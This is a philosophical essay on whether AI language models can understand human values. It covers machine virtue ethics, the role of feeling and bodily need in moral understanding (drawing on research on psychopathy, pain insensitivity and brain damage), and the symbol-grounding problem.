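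Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, concede more to machines but still answer no. They start from Aristotle's distinction between good character, which means reliably having the right feelings and wanting to do right, and practical wisdom, which is the ability to work out what is right when it isn't obvious. A nice teenager can have a good character without being wise. Groff and Symons assume for the sake of argument that engineers could train a machine to behave like the nice teenager, because habits are regular and machine learning picks up regularities. Practical wisdom is not regular in this way, and the only rule that covers it is to do what a wise person would do.

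Groff and Symons use conflicts between values as their main test of whether moral judgement can be learned from examples. In one case, someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, then gets a chance to hear a favourite band, which would mean a night away. An adolescent might insist that a promise is a promise, while some adults would forgive breaking this one. In a hospital, respect for the patient in a bed can conflict with fairness to others who need that bed. Groff and Symons cannot see how a system trained to honour both respect and fairness would choose between them. Perhaps it would need further training examples showing when to apply each principle, but the same question arises about those examples.

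This regress threatens a system that learns each principle separately. One of their examples is Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained to follow 19 rules and that had no way to settle conflicts among them. A language model also learns from many accounts of people weighing a promise against something they badly wanted, so it can learn how to weigh principles along with the principles themselves. Asked about the geraniums, a current model is more likely to suggest asking a neighbour to water them than to bang the table. It may still weigh badly in harder cases, but testing can show whether it does.

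Groff and Symons also have a deeper reason for their conclusion, which is that they define practical wisdom as a power that no regular sequence of situation and response can describe. They acknowledge that this commits them to a metaphysics in which powers are more basic than laws of nature. Many philosophers reject that metaphysics, and a utilitarian or a follower of Kant could ignore the argument. Even for someone who accepts the metaphysics, artefacts have powers too, so Groff and Symons would have to explain why a trained network could not have practical wisdom. Their account of training as the copying of regularities seems to assume that it could not.

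### Learning without written rules

The claim about rules was a serious obstacle for the programs of 1972, which engineers wrote by hand, but it is much less of one for neural networks. A nerve cell obeys something like a simple rule, firing fully if the stimulation passes a threshold and otherwise not at all. Yet Stenseke (2021) points out in *Artificial virtuous agents* that a person, whose brain is made up of some 86 billion of these cells, can act virtuously without following rules in that sense. The simple units of an artificial network could likewise produce behaviour that nobody can state as a rule. Stenseke cites small networks by Marcello Guarini that learned to sort actions into permissible and impermissible without explicitly using principles.

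Railton thinks children learn ethics in a similar way. Infants watch and listen for months before they can do much, forming expectations and correcting them when surprised. Because they most need to predict the people around them, they come to represent what those people want and believe. By nine months they can recognise other people's goals. In their second year, toddlers will try to help a stranger who has failed at a task, without encouragement or reward. At three or four, children in a range of cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason. Adults in many societies give small children little direct instruction, so Railton concludes that children work out much of this for themselves.

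Railton finds traces of this learning in adults. In his lectures at Michigan, about 80% of students say they would switch a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it kills one worker instead of five. About 75% say they would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. One popular explanation is that people recoil from using their own muscles to kill. So Railton also asks about beckoning to a man across the track, who then steps in front of the trolley and stops it with his body. 60 to 70% still say they would not do it. Most students would also trust a room-mate less for having pushed or beckoned, though not for having pulled the switch. Railton suspects they are asking what kind of person would do such a thing, using a model of people they built up over years and cannot put into words. He calls these polls only suggestive, since they are not controlled experiments.

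If Railton is right, human moral intuition comes from learning to predict, and the training of language models is more like human learning than the skeptic supposes. He proposes that machines learn as apprentices, working beside people on shared tasks. But the infants he describes are also trying to get fed and held, and they have to trust people before they have any evidence that trust is safe. His students, too, seem to ask how they would face the dead man's family, and many expect that they would feel shame. Railton holds that a machine could do without such feelings. His evidence shows that children learn a great deal by prediction, but those children also had needs and feelings, so it cannot show that prediction alone would have been enough.

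### Designing for virtue

Some researchers have concluded that machines should acquire virtues instead of rules. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, observe that Aristotle's ethics and machine learning both depend on experience. Aristotle thought no young man could have practical wisdom, because it requires familiarity with particular situations, which takes time. Berberich and Diepold would first build a system that can form habits, then place it in an environment where it can learn good ones through reinforcement learning. The reward would come from people's reactions, the system's review of its own actions, and its observation of people of exemplary character. They leave aside whether the result would be real or simulated morality. For practical purposes, they would call a machine moral if people dealing with it could not distinguish its conduct from a human's.

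Stenseke is wary of exemplars because people disagree about who is virtuous and why. He prefers to give the machine an overall goal modelled on *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's term for a flourishing life. If the designers define flourishing as an increase in some moral good X, the virtues are whatever traits help the machine increase X. A care-home robot and a self-driving car would need different virtues, suited to their jobs. Stenseke does not try to reproduce human rationality, autonomy and consciousness, which he considers beyond present engineering and ethically risky to attempt.

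The machine's behaviour then depends on what X is, which brings back a problem that Wallach and Vallor (2020) raise in *Moral machines*. Research on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people value, relies on concepts that suit computers, such as preferences and utility functions, and they argue that these concepts have no ethical significance in themselves. A utility function *u* gives every outcome a number, so that *u*(A) is greater than *u*(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B. A poisoner with consistent preferences has one, and so does the doctor who treats the poisoner's victims. Words like "cruel" and "brave" are different because they both describe an act and judge it. A machine that maximises X will be only as good as its designers' choice of X, and they cannot derive that choice from the mathematics.

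Wallach and Vallor conclude that people can be sure human-level AI is safe only if it embodies something like virtue or moral character. They recommend "virtue embodiment" over value alignment as a long-term goal for safety research. It would be strange to ask this of designers if machines could never achieve it. Embodying virtue in this sense means having a certain character, which leaves open whether a living body is required. If both their view and Groff and Symons's are right, nobody can guarantee the safety of such systems unless something short of full virtue is enough.

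Anthropic has moved some way towards virtue ethics in training Claude. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company was replacing a simple list of principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. The legal and policy site Lawfare reads the resulting constitution as a work of Aristotelian virtue ethics. According to the technology site The Decoder, Anthropic uses the document to generate artificial training data. Claude therefore still learns from examples, although many of them now presumably include reasons. Groff and Symons would expect this method to produce a system with wide knowledge but immature moral judgement.

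### A dying woman's question

Suppose a 71-year-old woman has cancer that has spread to her liver, and her doctors expect her to live two or three weeks. One evening, after her husband has gone home, she asks the nurse, "Am I getting better?"

If a dying patient asks at night whether she will recover, a program that follows the rule "never lie" cannot say yes, but it may tell her bluntly that she is dying or change the subject. Its programmers might add an exception for cases where the truth would seriously hurt someone, like the one the child learned in Dreyfus and Dreyfus's story. That exception covers nearly every deathbed, and would allow the cheerful lies that doctors once routinely told cancer patients. The programmers might then add that the program must tell her the truth if she wants to know. This is good advice, but some people who ask this question at night want the truth and others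 want company, and the rule does not give the program a way to recognise which she wants.

A network trained on thousands of conversations between good nurses and dying patients would need none of these rules. It would learn that good nurses seldom answer such a question straight away. They ask the patient what makes her wonder tonight, then tell her as much as she seems to want to know. The network would handle most patients well, but it may have learned what a good answer sounds like without learning what makes it good. Fjelland describes a network that told huskies from wolves with 90% accuracy, but did so by detecting the snow in most of the wolf photographs. A network with a similar fault might ask a woman the same gentle question a third time, when she has already answered it twice and repeating it only avoids answering her.

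The nurse with practical wisdom notices that there is a half-written letter on the table and that the woman waited for her husband to leave. She sees that the woman is asking how much time she has left. She sits down and says, "No, I don't think you are. If there are things you want to write, I'd write them now." She has also considered, if only in the background, how a lie would affect trust in the wider group, as Groff and Symons expect a wise person to do. If nurses lied to this woman, the patient in the next bed would have no reason to believe them either.

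The nurse therefore does not lie. The rule against lying was right here, but the nurse had to use judgement to decide nearly everything else. Anthropic's constitution similarly combines a preference for judgement with a few firm rules. It forbids Claude to tell even white lies and treats honesty as close to an absolute constraint. The blogger thezvi applauds this choice in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Anthropic thinks firm rules make sense where mistakes would be severe or where a model's judgement may not be robust enough.

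The nurse has an advantage over the network partly because she has more information. If someone told a language model about the letter and the husband, it might well draw the same conclusion, since novels and nurses' memoirs are full of such scenes. The example shows that no short list of rules can capture the skill, but it is much weaker evidence that the skill can't be learned from examples.

### What consequences teach

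The skeptic can reply that examples contain only what people said or did, which is often wrong. Early research was open to this objection because, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first systematic studies treated machine morality as predicting human moral judgements. Critics of one such system, Delphi, complained that its presentation blurred the line between describing people's opinions and telling people what is right. Newer work has a similar problem. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) scores models on practical wisdom by comparing their rankings of possible responses with orderings that at least 95% of respondents had confirmed, so a model that correctly disagreed with almost everyone would score poorly.

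People also learn from flawed examples, however. Children in the slave-owning town learned mostly from what their neighbours said and did, yet some of them later rejected slavery. Skeptics usually explain this by pointing out that after these early lessons, people act and have to live with the consequences.

Systems trained by reinforcement learning also act and are corrected, most reliably where a computer can check the result, as in programming. The feedback on an answer to the dying woman's question is much poorer, because whoever scores it does not see whether she asks for her husband the next morning or refuses to speak to anyone. A hospital could record such outcomes and train a model on them, which would answer part of the objection. But it could not record everything that matters, such as whether she finished the letter and was glad she had, and it could not ethically let a model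 learn by trial and error on dying patients. Young nurses do learn partly from mistakes with real patients, but they are supervised, and each makes far fewer mistakes than a network would need.

Responsibility is a less convincing requirement. A nurse has to answer to the patient, the family and her employer for what she says, which probably makes her more careful but can also make her evasive. Many legal systems protect judges from being sued over their rulings because fear of the consequences could distort their judgement. If responsibility improves judgement mainly by making people attentive, a machine may be attentive without it.

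Regret is harder to replace. In Dreyfus and Dreyfus's story, it serves partly to make the child less likely to repeat the mistake, and a penalty in training does that too. But somebody has to decide that the outcome was bad before giving a penalty. The child needs no rater to tell him that his friend's death was worse than a lie would have been, because he loved his friend. Other people shape such feelings, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus accept when they require regret to be socially appropriate, and a child in the slave-owning town might learn to feel no regret about a slave. Still, the child has feelings that others can shape. The skeptic's best remaining case is that a machine that learns from examples and scores has nothing comparable, and has to get every judgement of what went wrong from creatures that can be hurt.

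## Whether human values depend on feeling and bodily need

A skeptic who asks whether a machine can suffer is relying on an argument about what it takes for anything to matter to anyone. The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". In a fable he used as an example, a snake bites a farmer's son, who dies, and the farmer chops off part of the snake's tail. The snake then takes revenge on the farmer's animals. When the farmer brings a gift and proposes that they forget what happened, the snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son and the snake will never forget its tail. A program can easily store the moral, that nobody can trade one such loss against another. Haugeland thought that a reader who really understands it relies on having something of her own that she could not bear to lose.

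The argument from feeling has four steps:

1. Something matters to a being only if that being can fare well or badly.
2. Faring well or badly rests on bodily need and on affect, meaning feelings and emotions, including pleasure, pain and mood.
3. So nothing matters to a system without need or affect, although it can represent what matters to people.
4. A being to which nothing matters cannot understand values.

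A living thing can have needs without affect. A beech tree in a drought has an unmet need and is doing badly, but few people think the drought matters to the beech. The man on the ward is different because he feels something. The second step therefore seems to depend mostly on affect, and a skeptic has to explain why a machine could not have affect without a body that needs things.

The fourth step is also open to doubt. A vet can understand that a cow needs to lie down for half the day without wanting to lie in straw herself. The skeptic replies that the vet knows from her own experience what it is to be tired and uncomfortable and extends this knowledge to the cow, while a machine would have no such experience to start from.

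### From bodily need to feeling

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described how bodily feeling might guide choice. When a decision turns out badly, the person's heart races or her stomach tightens, and her brain links this reaction to the kind of situation that led to it. The next time she considers something similar, her brain partly re-creates the reaction before she has thought it through, and the option starts to look bad. Damasio called these reactions somatic markers. On his account, the older nurse would feel a slight dread when a colleague reached for the straps, which would make her look harder for another way.

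Damasio thought that the linking depends on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. One of his patients with damage there had normal intelligence but spent nearly half an hour weighing two possible dates for his next appointment. When Damasio suggested the second, the man agreed at once. Damasio's group also devised a card game with four decks, two of which pay more per card but lose money in the long run. Healthy players begin to sweat slightly before they reach for a bad deck and learn to avoid it, but patients with this damage generally do neither.

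It is less clear how much the body itself contributes. Maia and McClelland reported in 2004 that players usually know which decks are better by the time they choose well, so the sweating may be a result of the knowledge. In the same year, Heims and colleagues tested people with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control sweating and heart rate, and found that they did no worse at the game than healthy people. Damasio can reply that the brain simulates the bodily reaction when the body does not produce it, through what he called the "as-if body loop". This may save his theory, but if a simulated reaction is enough for an adult human, a skeptic about machines needs some other reason to say it could never be enough for a machine. Damasio and Kingson Man later proposed that engineers build machines with something like feelings.

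The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz defended the fourth step in a 2021 article on "moral zombies". She holds that algorithms are like the zombies philosophers imagine, which behave exactly like people but experience nothing. She argues that to an algorithm that feels nothing, values can only be items on a list with numerical weights, which recalls Dreyfus's complaint about tables of preferences. She thinks that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt it. In her view, beings that do not feel cannot value anything, so they cannot act for moral reasons or be accountable for what they do.

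A zombie would, by definition, give the junior nurse advice as good as her colleague's, so its failing would lie in responsibility and the inner basis of its judgements. Véliz's remark about pain is easier to test, because some people have never felt pain.

The British neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further and suggests that consciousness may require life. He starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts the causes of the signals it receives, including those from inside the body, the sensing of which is called interoception. It predicts these internal signals mainly to keep temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within the limits the body needs to survive (homeostasis), rather than to picture the organs accurately. According to Seth, moods and emotions are how this regulation feels from the inside. He adds that the regulation extends to single cells, which continually rebuild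 themselves, so nobody can neatly separate the brain's program from the material that runs it. He suspects that a computer simulation of a brain would not feel anything, just as a simulation of a storm does not make anything wet.

Seth presents this as a plausible position that nobody has proved. If it is true, no ordinary computer will ever feel anything, however good its software, though an artificial living thing might. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, reach a more permissive view from a similar starting point. They argue that present AI cannot replicate human consciousness, but they do not rule out, in principle, an artificial kind that differs profoundly from ours. They compare the problem to building life in a test tube. Biologists know all the molecular components of the simplest organisms, but nobody has yet assembled a living one from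 its separate parts.

### Functionalist and Kantian replies

Functionalists reject the claim that feeling requires living tissue. They define a mental state by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is a state that is caused by damage, seizes attention, makes the creature protect the injured part and teaches it to avoid the cause. If a state in a silicon chip did all of this, it would be pain. Functionalists accept that a simulated storm makes nothing wet, but they point out that a simulated calculation is a real calculation. They disagree with Seth about whether feeling is more like a storm, which a computer can only simulate, or more like a calculation, which it can actually perform.

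Taken strictly, functionalism might allow very few materials besides neurons to support consciousness. Farisco and colleagues cite the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that a complex, integrated function such as consciousness tightly constrains the material that performs it, including its fine detail. Farisco and colleagues also discuss integrated information theory, which is not functionalist. It implies that a digital simulation of the brain cannot be conscious, but that a computer built from neuron-like parts with the right feedback connections could be. Such a computer would not need to eat or keep itself alive, so even this theory gives the skeptic no reason to insist on a living body.

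Functionalism gives a reason to doubt that machines can never feel, but it does not show that any current system has feelings. A functionalist still has to find something in the machine that plays the role of pain, and a record of the word "pain" does not play that role.

Followers of Immanuel Kant attack the fourth step instead. Kant thought that moral requirements bind every rational being, including any that might lack human needs. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagines a philanthropist whose own grief has extinguished all his sympathy, but who still helps others because it is his duty. Kant thought the man's kindness had real moral worth only then. By this reasoning, a machine that helped for the same reason would not need sympathy for its help to have moral worth.

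The philosopher Jeanette Kennett used a similar idea in 2002 to explain why many autistic people who have trouble with empathy are conscientious. She suggested that a concern to act on reasons can motivate them as sympathy motivates others. Her critics answer that many autistic people feel strongly for others once they realise that someone is upset, so they may have trouble recognising distress rather than responding to it.

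Kant gave feeling a larger role than his example of the philanthropist suggests. In later work he held that a person with no moral feeling at all would be morally dead, and that people should not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons, because visiting them develops sympathy. The philanthropist has also known sorrow, and he can tell what would help because he remembers needing help. A duty to help gives little guidance to an agent that cannot work out what counts as helping. The Kantian has a good case that an agent can act morally without being moved by sympathy at the time, but a weaker case that an agent that has never felt anything can do so.

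### Three ways to depend on a body

This difference between never having had feelings and no longer having them is one reason to split the dependence premise into separate claims. Wine offers a rough parallel. It must contain alcohol. It needs yeast to ferment, but the winemaker can filter the yeast out afterwards. Loud music in a restaurant may change how it tastes, but wine doesn't depend on music. Similarly, feeling or need could be part of understanding a value, necessary only for acquiring that understanding, or merely an influence on it.

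- Constitutive dependence: feeling or needing something is part of what it is to understand a value, so whoever lacks the one lacks the other.
- Developmental dependence: a learner needs feelings or bodily needs to acquire the understanding, but could lose them later and keep what she had learned.
- Causal influence: bodily states push a judgement one way or another, as tiredness might make a nurse less patient.

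Constitutive dependence would help the skeptic most. A single being that clearly understood values and felt nothing would refute it, but a skeptic could always deny that the being understood. Developmental dependence is easier to study, by comparing people who lost a feeling early with people who lost it late. But it would support a weaker conclusion, since the way humans learn something need not be the only way. An engineer might also copy the finished abilities into a machine without making it develop as humans do. Causal influence hardly helps the skeptic, because something that affects how humans perform a task may be unnecessary for a machine performing the same task.

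### The rise and fall of disgust

Most experiments on feeling and morality change people's state for a few minutes and measure whether their moral judgements shift, so these experiments can show only that feeling has a causal influence on judgement. The best known concern disgust. In 2005 Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised volunteers to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, such as "often". The volunteers then judged misdeeds more harshly if the description contained the word. Some even disapproved of a student council member who was described only as picking discussion topics that would interest people. In 2008 Schnall and colleagues reported that a foul smell or a filthy desk could also make moral judgements harsher, at least in some people.

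These results had a wide influence. In their 2010 paper *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser referred to dozens of studies in which a change in emotional state had changed people's moral judgments, even though they argued that emotion matters less than most of their colleagues thought.

Later research found a weaker effect of disgust on moral judgment. Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 published and unpublished studies in 2015 and found an average effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation. When they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they found no detectable effect. Experiments with tastes and smells had shown larger effects than the rest, so Ghelfi and colleagues repeated one of these in 2020. In the original, a few dozen students drank something bitter, something sweet or water, and those who had the bitter drink judged misdeeds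 more severely. The replication, with 1,137 participants in eleven samples, found no such effect.

After the failed replications, skeptics can no longer cite these experiments as evidence that morality comes from bodily feeling. Even if a bad smell had made people condemn Dan, this would have shown that feeling can distort a judgement, not that a judge without feelings would misunderstand anything. The failed replications are also only weak evidence against the skeptics, since someone who has felt revulsion all her life may be able to judge a case without feeling it again.

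### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, who feel little or no physical pain from birth, provide a more direct test of Véliz's claim. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues asked such patients to rate the pain in imaginary situations described to them in words. Their ratings did not differ from those of people who feel pain normally. They were also about as ready as others to infer pain from facial expressions.

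The patients did less well with video clips of injuries in which the victim neither showed nor voiced pain. Their pain ratings were lower and more variable than the comparison group's, and they reacted with less aversion. More empathetic patients also saw more pain in the clips, which was not true of the comparison group. Danziger and colleagues concluded that people can recognise and feel for another's pain without having had it, but may badly underestimate it when emotional cues are missing and their own empathy is weak. In a hospital, such an observer might underestimate the pain of a patient who lies still and does not complain.

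A second study, described in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009), examined how patients who can't feel pain empathize with people who do. Danziger's team scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 healthy people while they watched injuries and pained faces. In both groups, the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex became active, two regions that many researchers had linked to a person's own pain. This activity went together with bodily arousal in the healthy people but not in the patients. Patients who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire showed more activity in regions that people use to take another's perspective. The patients may have been drawing on grief or rejection, which involve some of the same regions as physical pain.

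So Véliz's remark is too strong if she means physical pain, because these patients have a good grasp of what it is to hurt someone. She could instead claim that a person must have suffered in some way. The studies are consistent with that, since every patient had presumably been sad or afraid. Still, the patients' knowledge was most normal when the researchers used words, and less reliable when they had to judge an injury without anyone's reaction to guide them.

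Research on people born blind shows a similar division. They cannot see red, but they generally know that it is closer to orange than to blue. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to name the usual colour of a banana or a stop sign, but just as good at reasoning about why things have the colours they do. Both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations. Blind people must have learned much of this from conversation, since they could not have learned it by looking. They could also extend it to invented objects, so they had not memorised it piece by piece. This is roughly what Hills requires of someone who understands why an act is wrong.

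Someone could, however, know all this about red and still not find it beautiful, and nobody would accuse her of reasoning badly. If caring about cruelty is more like finding a colour beautiful than like knowing how it relates to other colours, blind people's success in learning about colour gives less reason for optimism about machines.

### Psychopathy and the weight of other people's fear

People with psychopathy may know about human values without caring about them. This personality disorder's features include shallow emotion, a lack of guilt and empathy, and impulsive or manipulative behaviour. Clinicians often assess it with a checklist of 20 traits, scoring each 0, 1 or 2 after an interview and a review of the person's records. If the argument from feeling is right, people with high scores should misunderstand values in ways that careful testing can detect.

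Cima and colleagues looked for such a misunderstanding in 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, comparing them with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. Each man answered "yes" or "no" to 21 dilemmas about harming someone, usually to save or benefit others. All three groups were more willing to cause harm indirectly, for example by flipping a switch, than by laying hands on the victim. The groups' answers did not differ, although a stressful task had raised levels of the stress hormone cortisol in the other men but not in the psychopathic men. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care, which would make them real examples of what philosophers call an amoralist.

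Fourteen men are too few to support much confidence in the findings. On four of the eleven dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit others, the psychopathic offenders approved of the harm 20 to 40% more often, and we cannot tell from so small a sample whether the difference was due to chance.

Another possibility is that the question's wording matters. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) gave dilemmas to 102 French students and asked both whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice one person to save many, but no more likely to call it acceptable. Tassy and colleagues suggest that Cima's team found no difference because it asked only whether the acts were moral, but that cannot be right, because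 Cima and colleagues report asking "Would you X?"

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in moral judgement. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies but 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the true figure may be lower than 0.14. A smaller analysis found that people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm when asked what is relevant to right and wrong, with a correlation of −0.26. They also gave somewhat less weight to fairness, purity and authority.

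Even the small overall correlation is difficult to interpret. Many of the studies counted willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as the unusual answer. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) point out that someone may give this answer because she cares more about the people saved or because she cares less about the person sacrificed. They review studies that separate these possibilities by varying, across versions of a story, whether acting does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or requires the act. Psychopathy is associated with weaker sensitivity to moral norms. A psychopath and a committed utilitarian may therefore both choose to push a man off a bridge for different reasons, and a test that records only their choice can't distinguish those reasons.

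Two studies had results closer to what the argument from feeling predicts. *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* (Young, Koenigs and colleagues, 2012) compared 20 psychopathic prison inmates with 25 others. In one of its 48 stories, Grace, visiting a chemical plant, puts white powder from a container labelled "sugar" into her friend's coffee. The powder is poisonous and the friend dies. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible), the psychopathic inmates rated such accidents 4.63 on average and the others 3.84, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The two groups agreed about deliberate harm and about failed attempts at harm.

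Young and colleagues think the victim's suffering affected the psychopathic inmates less. They are probably right, but it is hard to see this weaker reaction as a failure to understand, because Grace had no way of knowing about the poison. Someone who excuses her entirely may be judging her more fairly than someone who is still thinking about the victim.

The other study, *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015), tested three groups of 40, 39 and 51 people, mostly from around Georgetown University. The second and third groups read stories such as one in which a stranger in a park laughs at you and you throw a rock at him. In one version, he sees it coming, cries out and runs away unhurt. In another, the rock misses him and he walks on without noticing. People with few psychopathic traits judged the first version worse, but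 people with many did not, although they recognised just as well that the man was frightened.

They knew the fact but gave it no weight. Cardinale and Marsh quote a psychopathic sex offender who said much the same of his victims' terror: "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." If fear has never felt bad to him, he may not see what is wrong with causing it. This is the best evidence in the psychopathy research for the view that a missing feeling leaves a gap in moral understanding, but it is weak. In the two groups that read the stories, the result appeared only when Cardinale and Marsh divided each group into higher- and lower-scoring halves, and few if any participants would have counted as psychopaths by clinical standards.

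### Early and late brain damage

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can remove social emotion from an adult who has always had it. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six patients with this damage. The patients' intelligence was generally normal, but according to interviews and their families, they felt hardly any guilt, embarrassment or empathy. The patients responded to 50 scenarios, as did 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people.

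On most of these, the patients answered like everyone else. They all refused, for example, to abandon a baby just to avoid the burden of caring for it. They differed on 13 dilemmas that set a horrifying act against a larger benefit, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. The patients' odds of saying yes to these were about five times those of either comparison group. Koenigs and colleagues infer that normal judgement in such cases requires emotion, and that in the other cases the patients could rely on rules they already knew. Damasio, who worked on the study, says in Science News' *Feeling Right from Wrong* that people can judge dilemmas by reason alone, emotion alone or a mixture.

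Other findings support a causal role for emotion. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people who sweat more at such dilemmas are less likely to endorse the harm, while patients with this damage endorse it without the usual skin response. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, were more aroused than healthy people and more often refused to harm anyone.

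None of this shows that the patients with prefrontal damage judged badly. Many philosophers would also approve of smothering the baby if it was going to die anyway. The pattern also differs between kinds of emotional loss. Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues (2021), in *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury*, reviewed 27 studies, including two in which patients with the same kind of prefrontal damage judged accidents like Grace's more harshly than healthy people did. Psychopathic inmates judged them more leniently. If both groups have blunted emotions, blunted emotion has no single effect on moral judgement.

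The age at which the damage happens seems to matter more. Lloyd and colleagues conclude that the earlier it happens, the more it impairs moral thinking. The starkest cases are a woman who was run over by a vehicle at 15 months and a man who had a brain tumour removed at three months. Both grew up in stable homes with attentive parents and well-behaved siblings, but by their early twenties they stole, lied and showed no remorse. When asked about moral dilemmas, they thought mainly about avoiding punishment, as a ten-year-old might. Patients who suffer such damage as adults may behave badly, but they can usually still say what is right and explain why. Lloyd and colleagues also describe eight people whose damage occurred between birth and the age of sixteen. These eight were more willing than others to approve of breaking moral rules for their own benefit, while people with adult damage rejected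 such acts as firmly as healthy people did.

This is the skeptic's best evidence from patients, and it supports developmental dependence. These children had normal intelligence and parents who told them the rules, often for years, yet they did not absorb them. Being told the rules was apparently not enough without the feelings that ordinarily accompany them. The adults, who had already felt guilt and sympathy for decades, mostly kept what they had learned. That counts against the constitutive view, at least for social emotions.

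However, the samples are tiny, and the region also helps people learn from reward and punishment of every kind, which could also explain the results. The two patients injured in infancy did badly at Damasio's card game, which has nothing to do with morality, and each failed at least one ordinary puzzle that requires learning from mistakes. They may have lacked a way of learning, and perhaps also a source of concern. A machine that learns well from feedback would not have that learning problem, though it would still need someone to supply the feedback.

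### What every patient still has

All these people are alive and can feel something. Those who cannot feel pain still get hungry, grieve and fall in love. Psychopathic offenders seem to dislike physical pain as much as anyone. Koenigs and colleagues note that patients with prefrontal damage are quick to anger and turn down unfair offers of money more often than healthy people do. Each case therefore shows what happens when a person loses one source of feeling and keeps the others. The resulting difficulties are modest, but neither defenders of machines nor skeptics can infer from them whether a system with no feelings at all would also have only modest difficulties or would have no grasp of human values.

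The nearest human case to a mind without feeling may be a woman Damasio describes, who had a stroke that affected regions involved in emotion and movement. For months she lay in bed with her eyes open, hardly moving or speaking. After she recovered, she explained that her condition had not frightened her and that she had had nothing to say. Nobody could have tested her moral judgement during those months, because she would not have answered. People seem to need some affect to do anything at all, including talk. Language models answer moral questions without any good evidence of affect, so researchers can use them, but not patients like her, to study whether an answer can be right when nothing matters to whoever gives it.

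## What language models learn about bodies and feelings from text

A language model that advises the junior nurse uses the word "frightened" correctly. A skeptic may still doubt that it means anything by the word, because it has only encountered "frightened" alongside other words. Cognitive scientists call this the grounding problem, the question of how a word or symbol inside a system comes to stand for something in the world, beyond its connections to other symbols. The no-substitute premise depends heavily on the answer. If a system that learns from text does not understand what the text is about, then even a great deal of reading about pain cannot give it what people get from feeling pain.

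### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem by imagining someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. She looks up one string of characters, finds more strings, looks those up too, and never discovers that any of them means "horse". Harnad was writing about programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. He thought some symbols have to get their meaning from the senses, and he hoped neural networks would connect those symbols to the senses.

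Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models seem to have the same trouble even though they are neural networks. A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training adjusts the numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The vector for "horse" ends up near the one for "pony" without any contact with actual horses.

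In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. In their best-known thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. It chats well, but it has never seen a coconut and seems to have no idea that the word "coconut" stands for anything.

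Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be exposed as soon as a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Current language models handle such questions easily, though they have read a great deal about catapults and the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story so that the castaways never notice that the octopus is answering them. The intuition remains that the octopus's messages have meaning only for the people who read them. A castaway who telegraphs that he is ashamed of having eaten the last of the food may get a kind reply, but the octopus understands neither shame nor coconuts. On this view, a model's advice about cruelty has meaning only because the nurse reading it supplies that meaning.

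### Thinking without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) that a being could think without ever having had any senses, including a sense of its own body. He compares such a "pure thinker" to the floating man imagined by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. This man comes into existence fully grown and suspended in air, unable to see or to feel his limbs, but is still certain that he exists. A pure thinker could do arithmetic, prove that there are infinitely many primes and wonder what causes its thoughts.

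Chalmers knows of no human who could think without ever having had any senses, and he thinks a child born without any working sense would very probably never learn to think. That would mean humans need senses to develop thought, but it wouldn't follow that every possible mind does. He looks for a hidden feature of thought that would make senses necessary for any thinker and finds no convincing candidate, although he admits that his arguments are quick and that someone might yet find one.

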